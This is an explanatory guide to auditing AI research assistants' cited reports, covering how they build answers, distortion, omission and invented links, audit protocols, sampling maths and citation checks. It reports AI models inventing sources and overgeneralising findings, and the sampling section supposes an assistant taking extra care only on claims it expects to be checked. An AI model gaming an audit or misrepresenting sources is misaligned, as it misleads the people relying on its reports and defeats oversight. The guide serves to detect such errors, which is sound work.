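# Auditing how AI research assistants combine evidence from large document collections

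## How research assistants build an answer, and three ways it can go wrong

An AI research assistant takes a question, searches or reads many documents and writes an answer with citations. Research papers usually call it a deep research agent. It is built on a large language model, the kind of software that runs a chatbot, and can also issue searches and open documents. By late 2026 such assistants were ordinary office tools. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page for one such product, the user describes the outcome they need, picks websites or files, edits a proposed research plan and gets back a structured report with citations. OpenAI's training guide *Deep research* (2025) recommends the product for topics where the information is "scattered across many sources" and advises users to review those sources before they rely on a report.

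The advice is sound, but following it is a lot of work. A report may draw on hundreds of documents, and people use an assistant largely because they don't have time to read them. An audit is an organised way to follow the advice anyway. An auditor checks the finished answer against a fixed set of documents, called the *collection*, which might be a company's archive or a saved copy of everything a literature search found. To know where to look for errors, the auditor needs to understand how the assistant built the answer from the documents.

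### From a question to a cited report

*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one design, which divides the work among several agents. Each agent is a separate run of a language model with its own instructions. An *orchestrator* agent first turns the question into a list of tasks, each with a search query and a short description of the information to look for.

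The search narrows the collection before the assistant reads any documents. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, model an assistant with three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns only the title, web address and snippet of each top-ranked result, and the assistant has to fetch a page to read it. It can miss a document because the document ranked too low (perhaps its author used different words from the query) or because the snippet looked unpromising. Yu and colleagues list "surface-level skimming" among the common failures. The assistant relies on snippets, and when they lack the answer, it rewords the query or gives up instead of opening a page.

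Next, in the design that Câmara and colleagues describe, several *reader* agents go through the retrieved documents in batches and extract short pieces of evidence, each tagged with its document's identifier. The readers look for what the orchestrator requested and leave out other information. They also leave out the text around each extract. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats lost context as an error in its own right, because a sentence taken out of a long document may become impossible to interpret, or may seem to say something the document doesn't.

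An *aggregator* agent next merges the extracts for each task into a mini-report. Its job is to remove duplicates, reconcile or flag conflicts, and discard weak evidence. These steps involve substantial judgement. The aggregator can reduce five studies with the same finding to one sentence that doesn't show there were five. The mini-report may also not mention conflicts that the aggregator reconciled, and it omits evidence that the aggregator discarded as weak.

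The orchestrator now compares what it has with what it still lacks, and either issues new tasks or stops. It also stops when it reaches a preset limit on computing resources, even if the evidence is incomplete. The loop can be long, and Chen, Faria and colleagues note in *DR Tulu 2* that a single attempt at a question during training often takes hundreds of searches. An assistant has to keep its notes manageable over a run that long, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, covers consolidating and forgetting memory as standard components.

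Finally, a *writer* agent combines the mini-reports into the long report, and the system turns the identifiers into a reference list. The writer works from the mini-reports, two steps removed from the documents. In this design each identifier encodes a document's web address, so a citation points an auditor to a whole document even where the evidence was a single line.

Other systems divide the work differently. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source assistants that ranked at the top of a public leaderboard in May 2026. All three had the same broad roles: searchers that condense what the search engine returns, researchers that write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. They compare the process to a game of telephone, because each hand-over can degrade both content and citations, though error rates differ widely between stages.

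Much of this loss is deliberate, because readers want a report shorter than its sources. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a line from the AI company Anthropic's account of its research feature: "The essence of search is compression." An auditor has to find out whether the discarded material would have changed the answer, and whether the remaining material still means what it meant in the original.

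### Claims, passages and support

An auditor cannot judge a ten-page report as a single object, so the first job is to break it up. A *claim* is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can judge supported or unsupported on its own. "Injuries fell and staff liked the course" contains two claims, since either could hold without the other. A *passage* is a stretch of one document, from a sentence to a few paragraphs, that an auditor can quote as evidence. Here are three invented passages, from three documents about the same training course at the same warehouse:

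- Passage A: "Recorded injuries fell from 40 to 30 in the year after the training."
- Passage B: "Workers scored higher on a lifting test after the training than before it."
- Passage C: "The warehouse replaced its forklifts in the month of the training."

A passage *supports* a claim when a careful reader who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Passage A supports "Recorded injuries fell by ten in the year after the training." It does not support "The training made the warehouse safer", because a reader could accept A and still doubt that claim, even though it is plausible. A passage can also support a false claim. If the warehouse miscounted its injuries, the first claim is false, but A still supports it.

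The claim about the fall of ten is a *single-source claim* because one passage is meant to support it alone. A *joined claim* needs passages from two or more documents. "The year in which recorded injuries fell began with two changes, the training and new forklifts" is a joined claim because it takes passages A and C together to support it.

Joined claims are a large part of the reason for reading many documents at once, and some have been valuable. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls a case from 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson combined separate research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. No publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. The combined evidence yielded a new hypothesis, which is weaker than a finding that fish oil helps patients. An assistant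 that reported a treatment effect from the same papers would be claiming more than they support.

Precision and recall are common measures of both searches and answers. *Precision* is the share of the found or reported items that are relevant or correct. *Recall* is the share of all the relevant items that were found or reported. If a collection contains ten relevant documents and a search returns eight documents, six of them relevant, precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. It is easy to raise either measure by letting the other fall. For example, a search that returns the entire collection has perfect recall but doesn't filter out any irrelevant documents.

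The two differ in how hard they are to establish. To work out precision, someone inspects the eight documents that the search returned. To work out recall, someone needs to know the number ten, and that means looking among the documents that the search did not return. (The literature on research assistants also has a measure named "citation recall", which Hirsch and colleagues define as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. An answer can score perfectly on it after missing most of the relevant documents.)

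### Distortion, omission and invented links

A *distortion* is a claim that goes beyond its cited source, falls short of it or otherwise departs from it. Suppose an answer cites passage A for the sentence "The training cut injuries by a quarter". The arithmetic is right, but A reports a fall after the training without giving a cause, so the word "cut" adds a causal claim. A claim can also understate its source. "Recorded injuries did not rise after the training" follows from A and passes the test of support, but someone who read only that sentence would not guess that injuries had fallen by ten. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the claim adds anything to the passage and whether it omits anything important.

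An *omission* is evidence in the collection that bears on the question but is missing from the answer. If an answer reproduces A and B faithfully but leaves out C, every sentence in it is accurate, yet readers will probably credit the training with the whole fall in injuries because nothing suggests that the forklifts played a part. C could have been lost at almost any stage. The search may never have returned the document that contains it, or a reader agent may have opened the document and extracted nothing because its instructions were about training and C is about machinery. Yu and colleagues use the term "observation neglect" for cases where the assistant retrieves useful evidence and then doesn't use it. Any answer shorter than its sources will have omissions. Most are harmless, but those that would change a careful reader's conclusion are serious.

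An *invented link* is a connection asserted between passages that together do not support it. For example, an assistant might write, "Workers scored higher on a lifting test after the training, and this improvement brought recorded injuries down from 40 to 30." The first half accurately cites B and the second half accurately cites A, but the words "this improvement brought" come from neither. Nothing in A or B shows that any of the injuries came from lifting. They might have been forklift collisions, in which case passage C is the better explanation. The link might be true, but on this evidence it is a guess, and the sentence presents it as a finding.

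Even a close reading of the finished answer reveals little of this. An omission leaves no text to inspect. An invented link can sit between two sound citations, so a reader who checks both finds nothing wrong. A distortion is easier to catch, but only with the source open. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that the main effort in verifying such a report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, what the assistant ignored and where the evidence conflicts. They also explain why a bad citation so often looks like a good one. Retrieval software commonly matches texts by topic, so a claim that a treatment relieves a symptom will call up papers that mention both, including papers that found no benefit. A hurried reader sees that the cited paper's title fits the claim and doesn't check further.

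Good writing doesn't show that a system read its sources accurately either. In MS-Agent, one of the three systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, a small model (GPT-5 nano) condenses the web pages, while the much larger GPT-5 plans the report and edits the final text. The small model may do its part well, but readers can't judge that from the quality of the writing, which reflects GPT-5's work.

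Some systems add a reviewer agent to criticise the draft. Rasheed and colleagues observe that the reviewer often has the same evidence as the writer, so it can check that the report is consistent with that evidence but is poorly placed to notice evidence that neither received. Records of the run are more useful to an auditor. OpenAI provides a list of sources used and an activity history with each completed report, and an auditor should keep both. However, Rasheed and colleagues caution that such logs typically record the queries and the retrieved papers but not which evidence supports which claim, so the auditor has to reconstruct those links.

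### Systematic reviewing and relevance research

People were combining evidence from large literatures long before language models could, and two fields have worked out most of the checks an auditor needs.

Systematic reviews, which are most developed in medicine, answer a research question by gathering all the studies that meet criteria fixed in advance. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook from the health research network Cochrane, stress that reviewers use explicit methods and document them beforehand in a *protocol*. The protocol covers the question, the search, the rules for including studies, how to judge each study's reliability and how to combine the results. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, explain that knowing what the studies found may bias reviewers' choice of question or criteria, so they should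 make as many decisions as possible in ways that do not depend on the findings. At least two people independently carry out tasks such as selecting studies and extracting data. A full review often takes more than two years after the protocol is published. An assistant works in almost the opposite way, since what it finds in one round of searching determines what it looks for in the next. This is efficient and may well turn up documents that a fixed search would miss, but the auditor has to supply a rule for judging the selection because none was set beforehand.

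Relevance research belongs to information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search. It covers which documents bear on a question and how to measure whether a search found them. The standard tool is a test collection, which the textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) describes as a set of documents, a set of information needs, and judgements of which documents are relevant to which need. The article *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections* describes this as the Cranfield approach, which goes back to experiments in the 1960s. Relevance is judged against the need, not the words of the query. A warehouse manager who types "training injuries" has no use for an article about sprinters who pull muscles in practice, even though it matches the query. *Test Collections*, a set of university lecture slides, gives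 the working definition used by TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, in which a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use anything in it. This definition suits an audit because the assistant's task is to write a report. The same slides warn that people disagree about relevance and that assessors need clear guidelines. Relevance also doesn't imply quality, so a badly run study of the right training programme is still relevant, and how much weight it deserves is a matter for the methods of systematic reviewing.

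### The running example: an invented audit

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a training programme reduces workplace injuries. The manufacturer and all the figures that follow are invented. The manufacturer has a collection of 5,000 published studies, site evaluations, injury logs and maintenance records, and it puts the question to a research assistant. The assistant opens 200 of the documents and writes a report with 120 checkable claims, of which 80 are single-source claims and 40 are joined claims.

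The manufacturer then hires an auditor, who has the report, the whole collection and a record of which documents the assistant opened. The auditor reads the 200 opened documents and judges 52 of them relevant to the question. Nobody knows how many of the unopened documents are relevant.

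## Setting the terms of the audit and choosing which claims to check

It is safer to set the rules for an audit before checking any claims, in an *audit protocol* modelled on the one that systematic reviewers write. Otherwise, the auditor ends up making the rules during the audit. For example, if a claim about a factory cites a study of office workers, the auditor may have to decide whether the study counts as evidence after seeing what it found.

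### What to write down and what to save

The protocol for the invented audit fits on a page. It begins with the question and the decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to extend the training to every site.

The next step is to write eligibility rules, which define which documents count as relevant. It is easy to make them too narrow. For example, a rule that admits only documents about training would exclude a maintenance record about new forklifts. A better rule also admits documents about other changes at the same sites in the same period. The report usually exists before anyone hires an auditor, so someone who hasn't read it should write the rules.

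The protocol then names the collection and a cut-off date, so that the assistant isn't faulted for missing studies published after it ran. The auditor freezes the collection by copying all 5,000 documents to read-only storage. It helps to record a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they change. These steps matter most for web pages, because an accurate claim can look like a distortion if the page has changed since the assistant read it.

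The auditor also saves whatever records remain from the run: the assistant's version and instructions, its queries and their results, the documents it opened, its notes and its drafts. Running the assistant again can't replace these records because, as Rasheed and colleagues point out, the model may make different choices the second time. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four widely accessible AI search tools over sixteen runs, keeping at most 20 records from each. Precise search strings worked better than plain-language requests, but the set of results still varied between repeated runs, even though each record in it could be correct.

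Some commercial products don't provide their notes or drafts. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, a set of slides on choosing AI tools for reviews, Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell reviewers to ask whether anyone has recorded the model version and prompts. They also say reviewers should consider not using a tool if they have no way to audit its outputs. An auditor who has only the final report and the sources can still check claims, but will struggle to find where an error arose.

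The last terms to set are the acceptable error rates. In *Right tool, right job*, an article for Cochrane, Flemyng writes that reviewers have not agreed what counts as "good enough" for an AI tool, and advises them to set their own limits in advance. She gives the limits from CESAR, a Cochrane study testing AI tools on roughly 15 review updates. The researchers drop a screening tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% interval around the percentage it finds is below 95%. They also drop a data extraction tool that makes major errors more than 3% of the time.

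CESAR uses the upper end of the interval, which gives a tool the benefit of the doubt. That makes sense when deciding whether to give up on the tool. An auditor is deciding whether someone can rely on a report, so the unfavourable end matters more. The protocol should specify which end the auditor will use.

### Counting documents with the PRISMA diagram

PRISMA 2020 is a guideline for reporting systematic reviews, best known for its flow diagram, which accounts for every item from the first search to the final list. A *record* is a database entry such as a title and abstract, a *report* is the full document, and a *study* is the underlying research, which several reports may describe.

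The review *Palliative and end-of-life nursing care in Saudi Arabia* shows how much the counts can reveal. The search produced 412 records. The reviewers removed 154 duplicates and 24 other records, including 8 that automation tools had marked as ineligible. They screened the remaining 234 by title and abstract, rejected 120, and looked for the full text of the other 114. They could not obtain 100 of these, and they included all 14 that they did obtain. Someone told only that the review included 14 studies would not know that the reviewers never read the full text of most of the records that passed screening.

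An auditor can try to fill in the same diagram for a research assistant, and the gaps are informative.

| Count in the PRISMA diagram | What an assistant's log can supply |
|---|---|
| Records identified | The number, if the log keeps the results of each query as well as its wording |
| Duplicates removed | Nothing directly, but the auditor can work it out from the results |
| Records screened and excluded | The number of results that the assistant never opened, but not whether it considered each one |
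| Reports sought but not retrieved | The number, if the log keeps failed attempts to open a document |
| Reports assessed for eligibility | The number of documents opened (200 in the invented audit), which may be more than the assistant assessed |
| Reports excluded, with reasons | Usually nothing: an opened document that the report doesn't cite may be irrelevant, or the assistant may have overlooked its evidence |
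| Studies included | The number of documents cited, but not which of them describe the same study |

The largest gap is the lack of reasons for screening decisions. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the deep research tools in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity do not show which papers they screened or excluded, or why. The paper's own system saves the query, settings, counts and any errors, and attaches a one-sentence reason to each screening decision, so a fuller log is possible.

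The reasons in such a log can still be wrong. In 2026, Xue and colleagues tested their system with three models (gpt-6-luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) on 5,614 records that experts had already screened. Its best macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.776. They had refined the procedure on the same records, so it might do worse on new ones.

According to a footnote in the PRISMA diagram, which *Quantitative somatosensory assessments in patients with persistent pain following groin hernia repair* reproduces, reviewers who used automation tools should report how many records a human excluded and how many the tools excluded. If an assistant worked alone, the human count is zero, and the audit report should say so. Reviewers may soon have to report more. In September 2026 Cochrane reported that its bias methods group was helping to lead a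 partial update of PRISMA 2020 to cover AI tools, and an update of PRISMA-P, the companion guideline for protocols.

### What the joint statement and RAISE require

Systematic reviewers have also had to decide how much to use AI in their own work. In November 2025, four organisations that support or publish reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint position statement on the conditions for using it (Flemyng et al., 2025). The statement endorses the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, tool developers and others.

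The people who write the review remain responsible for its content, methods and findings, and for the decision to use AI. They have to show that the tool will not undermine the review's rigour. By the same logic, the manufacturer in the invented audit is responsible for what it does with the assistant's report, and cannot pass that responsibility on to the software company.

The reporting rules are the most detailed part. Authors must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", for example about whether a study is eligible, what its data are, how to combine results from two or more studies or how strong the evidence is. An AI research assistant makes most of these judgements in a single run. Authors generally don't need to mention help with spelling and grammar. They should give the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it suits the task, its limitations,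 and any financial or other interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts and outputs. The statement includes a template for reporting most of this in a protocol, and an auditor can use it almost unchanged.

The statement requires human oversight and ties it to the decision whether to use a tool, but doesn't specify how much of the output a person has to read. Thomas and Hair are more specific in their April 2026 slide presentation, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. They distinguish *verification*, in which review authors check that the AI's outputs are correct, from *validation*, in which they test whether the tool performs well enough for their particular review.

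RAISE has changed since the joint statement appeared. Thomas and Hair date the first version to September 2024 and the second, now three papers, to summer 2025, followed by two updates. The template in their slides adds a line on human oversight, where authors describe how they reviewed, verified or overrode the AI's outputs. The joint statement seems to remain in effect, and Cochrane still taught its expectations in *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*, an October 2026 webinar. The statement tells readers to use the latest version of RAISE, so an audit protocol should record which version it follows.

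Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software, gives its own reading of the April 2026 version of RAISE in its guide *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. According to the guide, RAISE advises against using AI to interpret results or summarise across studies, which is what research assistants do. The company also takes human verification in RAISE to mean that someone typically has to read and amend the entire output. Checking a sample of claims would not meet that requirement. The manufacturer can use a sample to estimate roughly how reliable the report is, but that would not make the report fit to publish as a systematic review.

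### Splitting the report into claims

With the protocol settled, the auditor turns the report into a numbered list of claims. This looks like clerical work, but a careless split can hide the worst errors. Suppose the report in the invented audit contains this sentence, which draws on passages A and B from the warehouse:

> Recorded injuries at the warehouse fell by a quarter in the year after the training, probably because workers had learned to lift more safely.

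A bad split produces two claims:

- Injuries fell by a quarter.
- Workers learned to lift more safely.

The first has lost the place, the period and the word "recorded", so nobody can tell which injuries it is about. The larger loss is "probably because". The explanation has vanished from the list, and an auditor could pass both claims without ever asking whether safer lifting had anything to do with the fall. A good split keeps it:

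1. Recorded injuries at the warehouse fell by a quarter in the year after the training. (Single-source, from passage A.)
2. Workers at the warehouse had learned to lift more safely after the training. (Single-source, from passage B.)
3. Safer lifting by these workers was probably the reason for the fall in recorded injuries at the warehouse in the year after the training. (Joined, from passages A and B.)

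The auditor has replaced words such as "it" and "these results" with the things they refer to, so each claim now makes sense on its own. The auditor has also kept every qualifier, including "probably". Dropping a qualifier would make the audit too harsh, because the assistant would seem to claim more than it wrote, and adding one would make the audit too generous.

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023, and it has strongly influenced the practice of scoring a text piece by piece. It breaks a text into short "atomic facts" and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. They tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source, and the version of ChatGPT available then scored 58%. Reporting a percentage was a real improvement on judging a whole page true or false.

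Wanner and colleagues (2024) later showed, in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, that the score for the same text changes with how it is split into claims. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argued that the smallest claims often lose the context a checker needs, and that a claim should include just enough extra detail to be understood on its own. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, looked at paragraphs that mix true facts about different people with the same name. Each fact passes when checked separately, but the paragraph describes someone who doesn't exist. This error is close to an invented link, and it is the reason to list the connection between two facts as a separate claim.

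A fault rate means little without the list of claims it is based on. The auditor should write the rules for splitting text into claims into the protocol, have a second person split a few pages independently, and settle any differences before checking begins.

Claims also differ in how much harm they do if they are wrong. An error in the year of a study may not matter, while an error about whether the training caused the fall could do the manufacturer a great deal of harm. Two grades are enough for most purposes. A claim is *serious* if getting it wrong could change the decision, and *minor* otherwise. Someone who understands the decision should assign the grades before the checking starts, because people are tempted to call a claim minor once it has failed.

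### How many claims to check

The auditor checks all 40 joined claims in the invented report because they contain most of the assistant's own reasoning. A sample of the 80 single-source claims is enough.

The sample size depends partly on how much time the auditor has. Rasheed and colleagues define *audit effort* as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, measured on a representative sample of claims. A short trial is enough to estimate it. At 15 minutes a claim, checking all 80 claims would take 20 hours, so the auditor settles on 40, which would take ten.

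Suppose 2 of the 40 sampled claims are faulty. The best estimate of the fault rate is 2/40, or 5%, which would mean about four faulty claims among the 80. But another sample of 40 might have included none of those four, or all of them. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 40 runs from about 0.6% to 17%, and rates outside that range fit the result poorly. A sample of 40 would contain two or more faults only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.6%, and two or fewer only about 2.5% of the time if it were 17%.

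A sample with no faults also leaves some doubt about the true fault rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of finding no faults in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. If an audit finds no faults in 40 claims, the true rate could still be about 7.5% (3/40).

These figures come from the binomial distribution, which assumes the 40 claims were drawn from an unlimited supply. That assumption suits an estimate of how often the assistant makes mistakes on claims like these, but it is too cautious for this one report, which has only 80 single-source claims, half of which the auditor has now seen. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for the finite total and puts the number of faulty claims between 2 and 10 out of 80, or 2.5% to 12.5%. After a clean sample, the counterpart of the rule of three allows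 at most 4 faults in the 80, or 5%. The protocol should also name the calculation, because the choice can decide the outcome. If the manufacturer had set a limit of 15% for the upper end of the interval, a report with two faults in the sample would fail under the binomial calculation but pass under the hypergeometric one.

These intervals don't account for mistakes by the checker, whether a person or an AI judge. The auditor also shouldn't pool the 80 checked claims into one percentage without weighting them, because that would give the joined claims too much influence. Each sampled single-source claim represents two in the report, so it counts twice in an overall rate.

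Sampling is also poor at catching a single error. If exactly one of the 80 claims is faulty, a sample of 40 has a 50% chance of missing it. An auditor with time to spare should therefore check any serious claims left out of the sample, and report those results separately, because adding hand-picked claims to the sample would bias the estimate.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the claims are drawn at random. The errors don't have to be randomly distributed, and they often won't be. An assistant may do well on the summary and badly on a table near the end, where it was working from older notes. An auditor who checked only the first 40 claims would then judge the manufacturer's report to be much more accurate than it is. Numbering the claims and having a computer pick 40 at random removes that problem, however the errors cluster.

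The assistant must also not be able to know which claims the auditor will check. Otherwise the assistant, or a company tuning it to pass audits, could take more care with those claims than with the rest. Suppose 8 of a report's 80 claims are faulty and the auditor checks 40. If the 40 are fixed in advance and all 8 faulty claims are in the other half, the audit will never find them. If the auditor draws the 40 at random after the report is final, the chance of missing all 8 is below 0.3%. A corrected report needs a new draw for the same reason, since the first 40 claims are now known.

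## Checking a claim against the passage it cites

The auditor now has 40 single-source claims to compare with their sources. Some bad citations take seconds to spot and others take an hour, so it saves time to begin with the easy checks and stop at the first failure. The checks form a ladder:

1. The source exists.
2. The source opens.
3. The source is on the topic of the claim.
4. A passage in the source supports the claim.
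5. The claim keeps the passage's scope, certainty, population, numbers and dates.

Step 5 is technically part of step 4, since a passage doesn't support a claim that exaggerates it. It is listed separately because a checker who finds a passage on the right subject, with the right number in it, tends to accept the claim without checking further. Step 5 also catches claims that understate a source, which can pass step 4.

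Claims that cite the same source can share the first three steps. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 test tasks for research assistants, uses an AI judge that groups claims by link and fetches each page once. The judge reads only the opening of each page to decide whether the page is on topic, and checks individual claims only if it is.

### Sources that don't exist or don't open

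When the collection is frozen, an auditor can complete the first two steps by looking up each cited document. A citation to something outside the collection needs an explanation. The assistant may have used the open web or the model's training data, or made the source up.

Web links are harder to judge, because a dead link may point to a page that has gone offline or to one that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to tell these cases apart by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy of a page, they judged that it had probably never existed.

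They tested ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all old by late-2026 standards. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were dead with no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rates of both and cited the most links, at 113 per question. OpenAI's deep research product had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% with no archived copy, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages.

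The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a page never existed. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because they didn't count a page as dead if it blocked their software. But real pages missing from the archive would push the figures up, so the true figures could be higher or lower. An auditor who finds a dead link with no archived copy should search for the title before calling the source invented.

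Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block software, but most of the ones the researchers followed up were live. The model must also be able to use the tool well. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. An auditor can reasonably expect a current assistant's links to work, but working links are weak evidence that its claims are right.

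### Finding the passage

Bad citations usually point to documents on the right subject, because retrieval software is good at finding such documents. Most of the work is in step 4. If the citation points to a whole document, the auditor has to search it for the claim's key terms and numbers, then for synonyms, and then go through the tables, footnotes and appendices.

When the cited passage fails, the auditor should record how. Suppose an invented claim, "Recorded injuries at the second plant fell after the training", cites page 4 of an evaluation of that plant. There are three possible verdicts:

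- *Contradicted*: the evaluation shows that recorded injuries rose.
- *Not found*: the evaluation covers attendance and test scores, and contains nothing about injuries.
- *Supported elsewhere*: page 4 is about attendance, but a table on page 19 shows the fall.

A claim that contradicts its source could change the manufacturer's decision. A claim that the auditor can't find in its source may still be true, but it needs another source or must be removed. If a claim is supported elsewhere in the document, only the page number needs correcting.

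Many checking tools don't distinguish claims that are absent from the cited source from claims that the source contradicts. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025), for example, sorts citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain, and its "unsupported" label covers both kinds. Someone would have to reopen every source with that label to learn which errors were dangerous.

A verdict of "not found" is also only as reliable as the search behind it. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a checker for citations to particular pages. It judges each claim on the cited page alone and, if the claim fails, searches up to two pages on either side for a better one. When they planted citations to the wrong page, the right page was within that range 69% of the time. In the remaining cases, the system's rule is to delete the claim, even though the evidence is in the document.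 An auditor should therefore record how much of each document they searched.

Scanned documents need extra care, and a collection with old injury logs and maintenance records will probably have many. Qian and colleagues ran their checker with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gemini version accepted 90% of the correctly cited claims when it had page images, but 73% at best when it had only the text that software had extracted from the scans. If a text search of a scan finds nothing, the auditor should look at the page itself.

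### Keeping the passage's meaning

A claim can cite the right passage and still mislead. Suppose the report in the invented audit contains the claim "Training reduces workplace injuries by 30%". The cited evaluation contains this passage:

> New hires at two plants had 30% fewer recorded hand injuries in the six months after the course than in the six months before it, although both counts were small.

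The number matches, and a quick check would pass the claim. A comparison of each element gives a different result.

| Element | Passage | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recorded hand injuries | Workplace injuries |
| Certainty | A before-and-after difference between small counts | An established effect of training |
| Population | New hires at two plants | Workers in general |
| Numbers | 30% lower | 30% lower |
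| Dates | Six months before and after the course | No period given |

This is one of the two faulty claims in the invented sample of 40. The other cites an evaluation as evidence that injuries fell, but the evaluation never mentions such a decrease.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often AI summaries broaden findings in this way. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and checked whether each summary applied a result to a whole category of people instead of those studied, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

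One of their examples concerns the diabetes drug dulaglutide. In the original, two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added a claim about safety, which the conclusion it was summarising did not mention.

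In the study, 20% of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary in March 2025, the share of summaries containing one was 89% for Llama 3.3 70B, 65% for ChatGPT-4o, 46% for DeepSeek and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three Claude models they tested differed significantly from the original abstracts. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

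Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the results worse overall. DeepSeek's figure rose from 46% to 87%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. An auditor shouldn't rate an assistant more highly because its instructions say "be accurate".

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by expert human writers. Their abstract describes the AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This wording is a slip that step 5 should catch, because the underlying figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. ChatGPT-4o's 65% is 3.25 times the abstracts' 20%, but the odds are about 7.4 times as high (1.86 against 0.25). When an outcome is common, reading an odds ratio as a ratio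 of probabilities exaggerates the difference.

Peters and Chin-Yee also applied a strict standard, counting "coffee does not increase" as broader than "coffee did not increase", and they didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. An auditor might reasonably grade a change of tense as minor and the omission of the population studied as serious. The chatbots in the study summarised one text at a time. A research assistant condenses its material repeatedly, which gives it more chances to drop a qualifier, but the study didn't measure how often that happens.

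A later paper, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests one possible cause. Language models in the study rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did, including generalisations with no stated limits. The higher ratings may sometimes be right, since DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by pointing to established findings. But an AI judge with the same leaning might pass a claim that omits the limits stated in the passage it cites. Step 5 seems to be the hardest to automate. When Qian and colleagues tested their checker on errors that models had made naturally, it caught every claim with no support, and the errors it missed were all partly supported claims.

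### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures summarise the results:

> Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations
>
> Citation recall = claims that their cited sources support ÷ all claims

Here is a four-claim report on the invented warehouse, using passages A, B and C from earlier:

| Claim | Cites | Passage that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded injuries fell from 40 to 30 in the year after the training. | A | A |
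| 2. Workers scored higher on a lifting test after the training. | B | B |
| 3. The warehouse replaced its forklifts in the month of the training. | None | C |
| 4. The training caused the fall in recorded injuries. | A | None |

Two of the report's three citations support their claims, so its citation precision is 2/3, or 67%. Two of its four claims have a supporting citation, so its citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Claim 3 counts against recall even though passage C would support it, because the report doesn't cite C for that claim.

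Either measure is misleading alone. Deleting the bad citation from claim 4 would raise precision to 100% without making the claim any better. Attaching all three passages to every claim would raise recall to 75%, but only 3 of the 12 citations would be right, and readers would have to work out which. (Both calculations assume that each citation should support its claim alone, which isn't true of joined claims.)

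In the invented audit, 38 of the 40 sampled claims pass, so citation recall in the sample is 95%. A claim supported only elsewhere in the cited document could count as a pass or a fail, and the protocol should specify which before checking starts.

### How research assistants score

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues turned most of the ladder into automatic tests. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. A program then paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. AI judges decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence.

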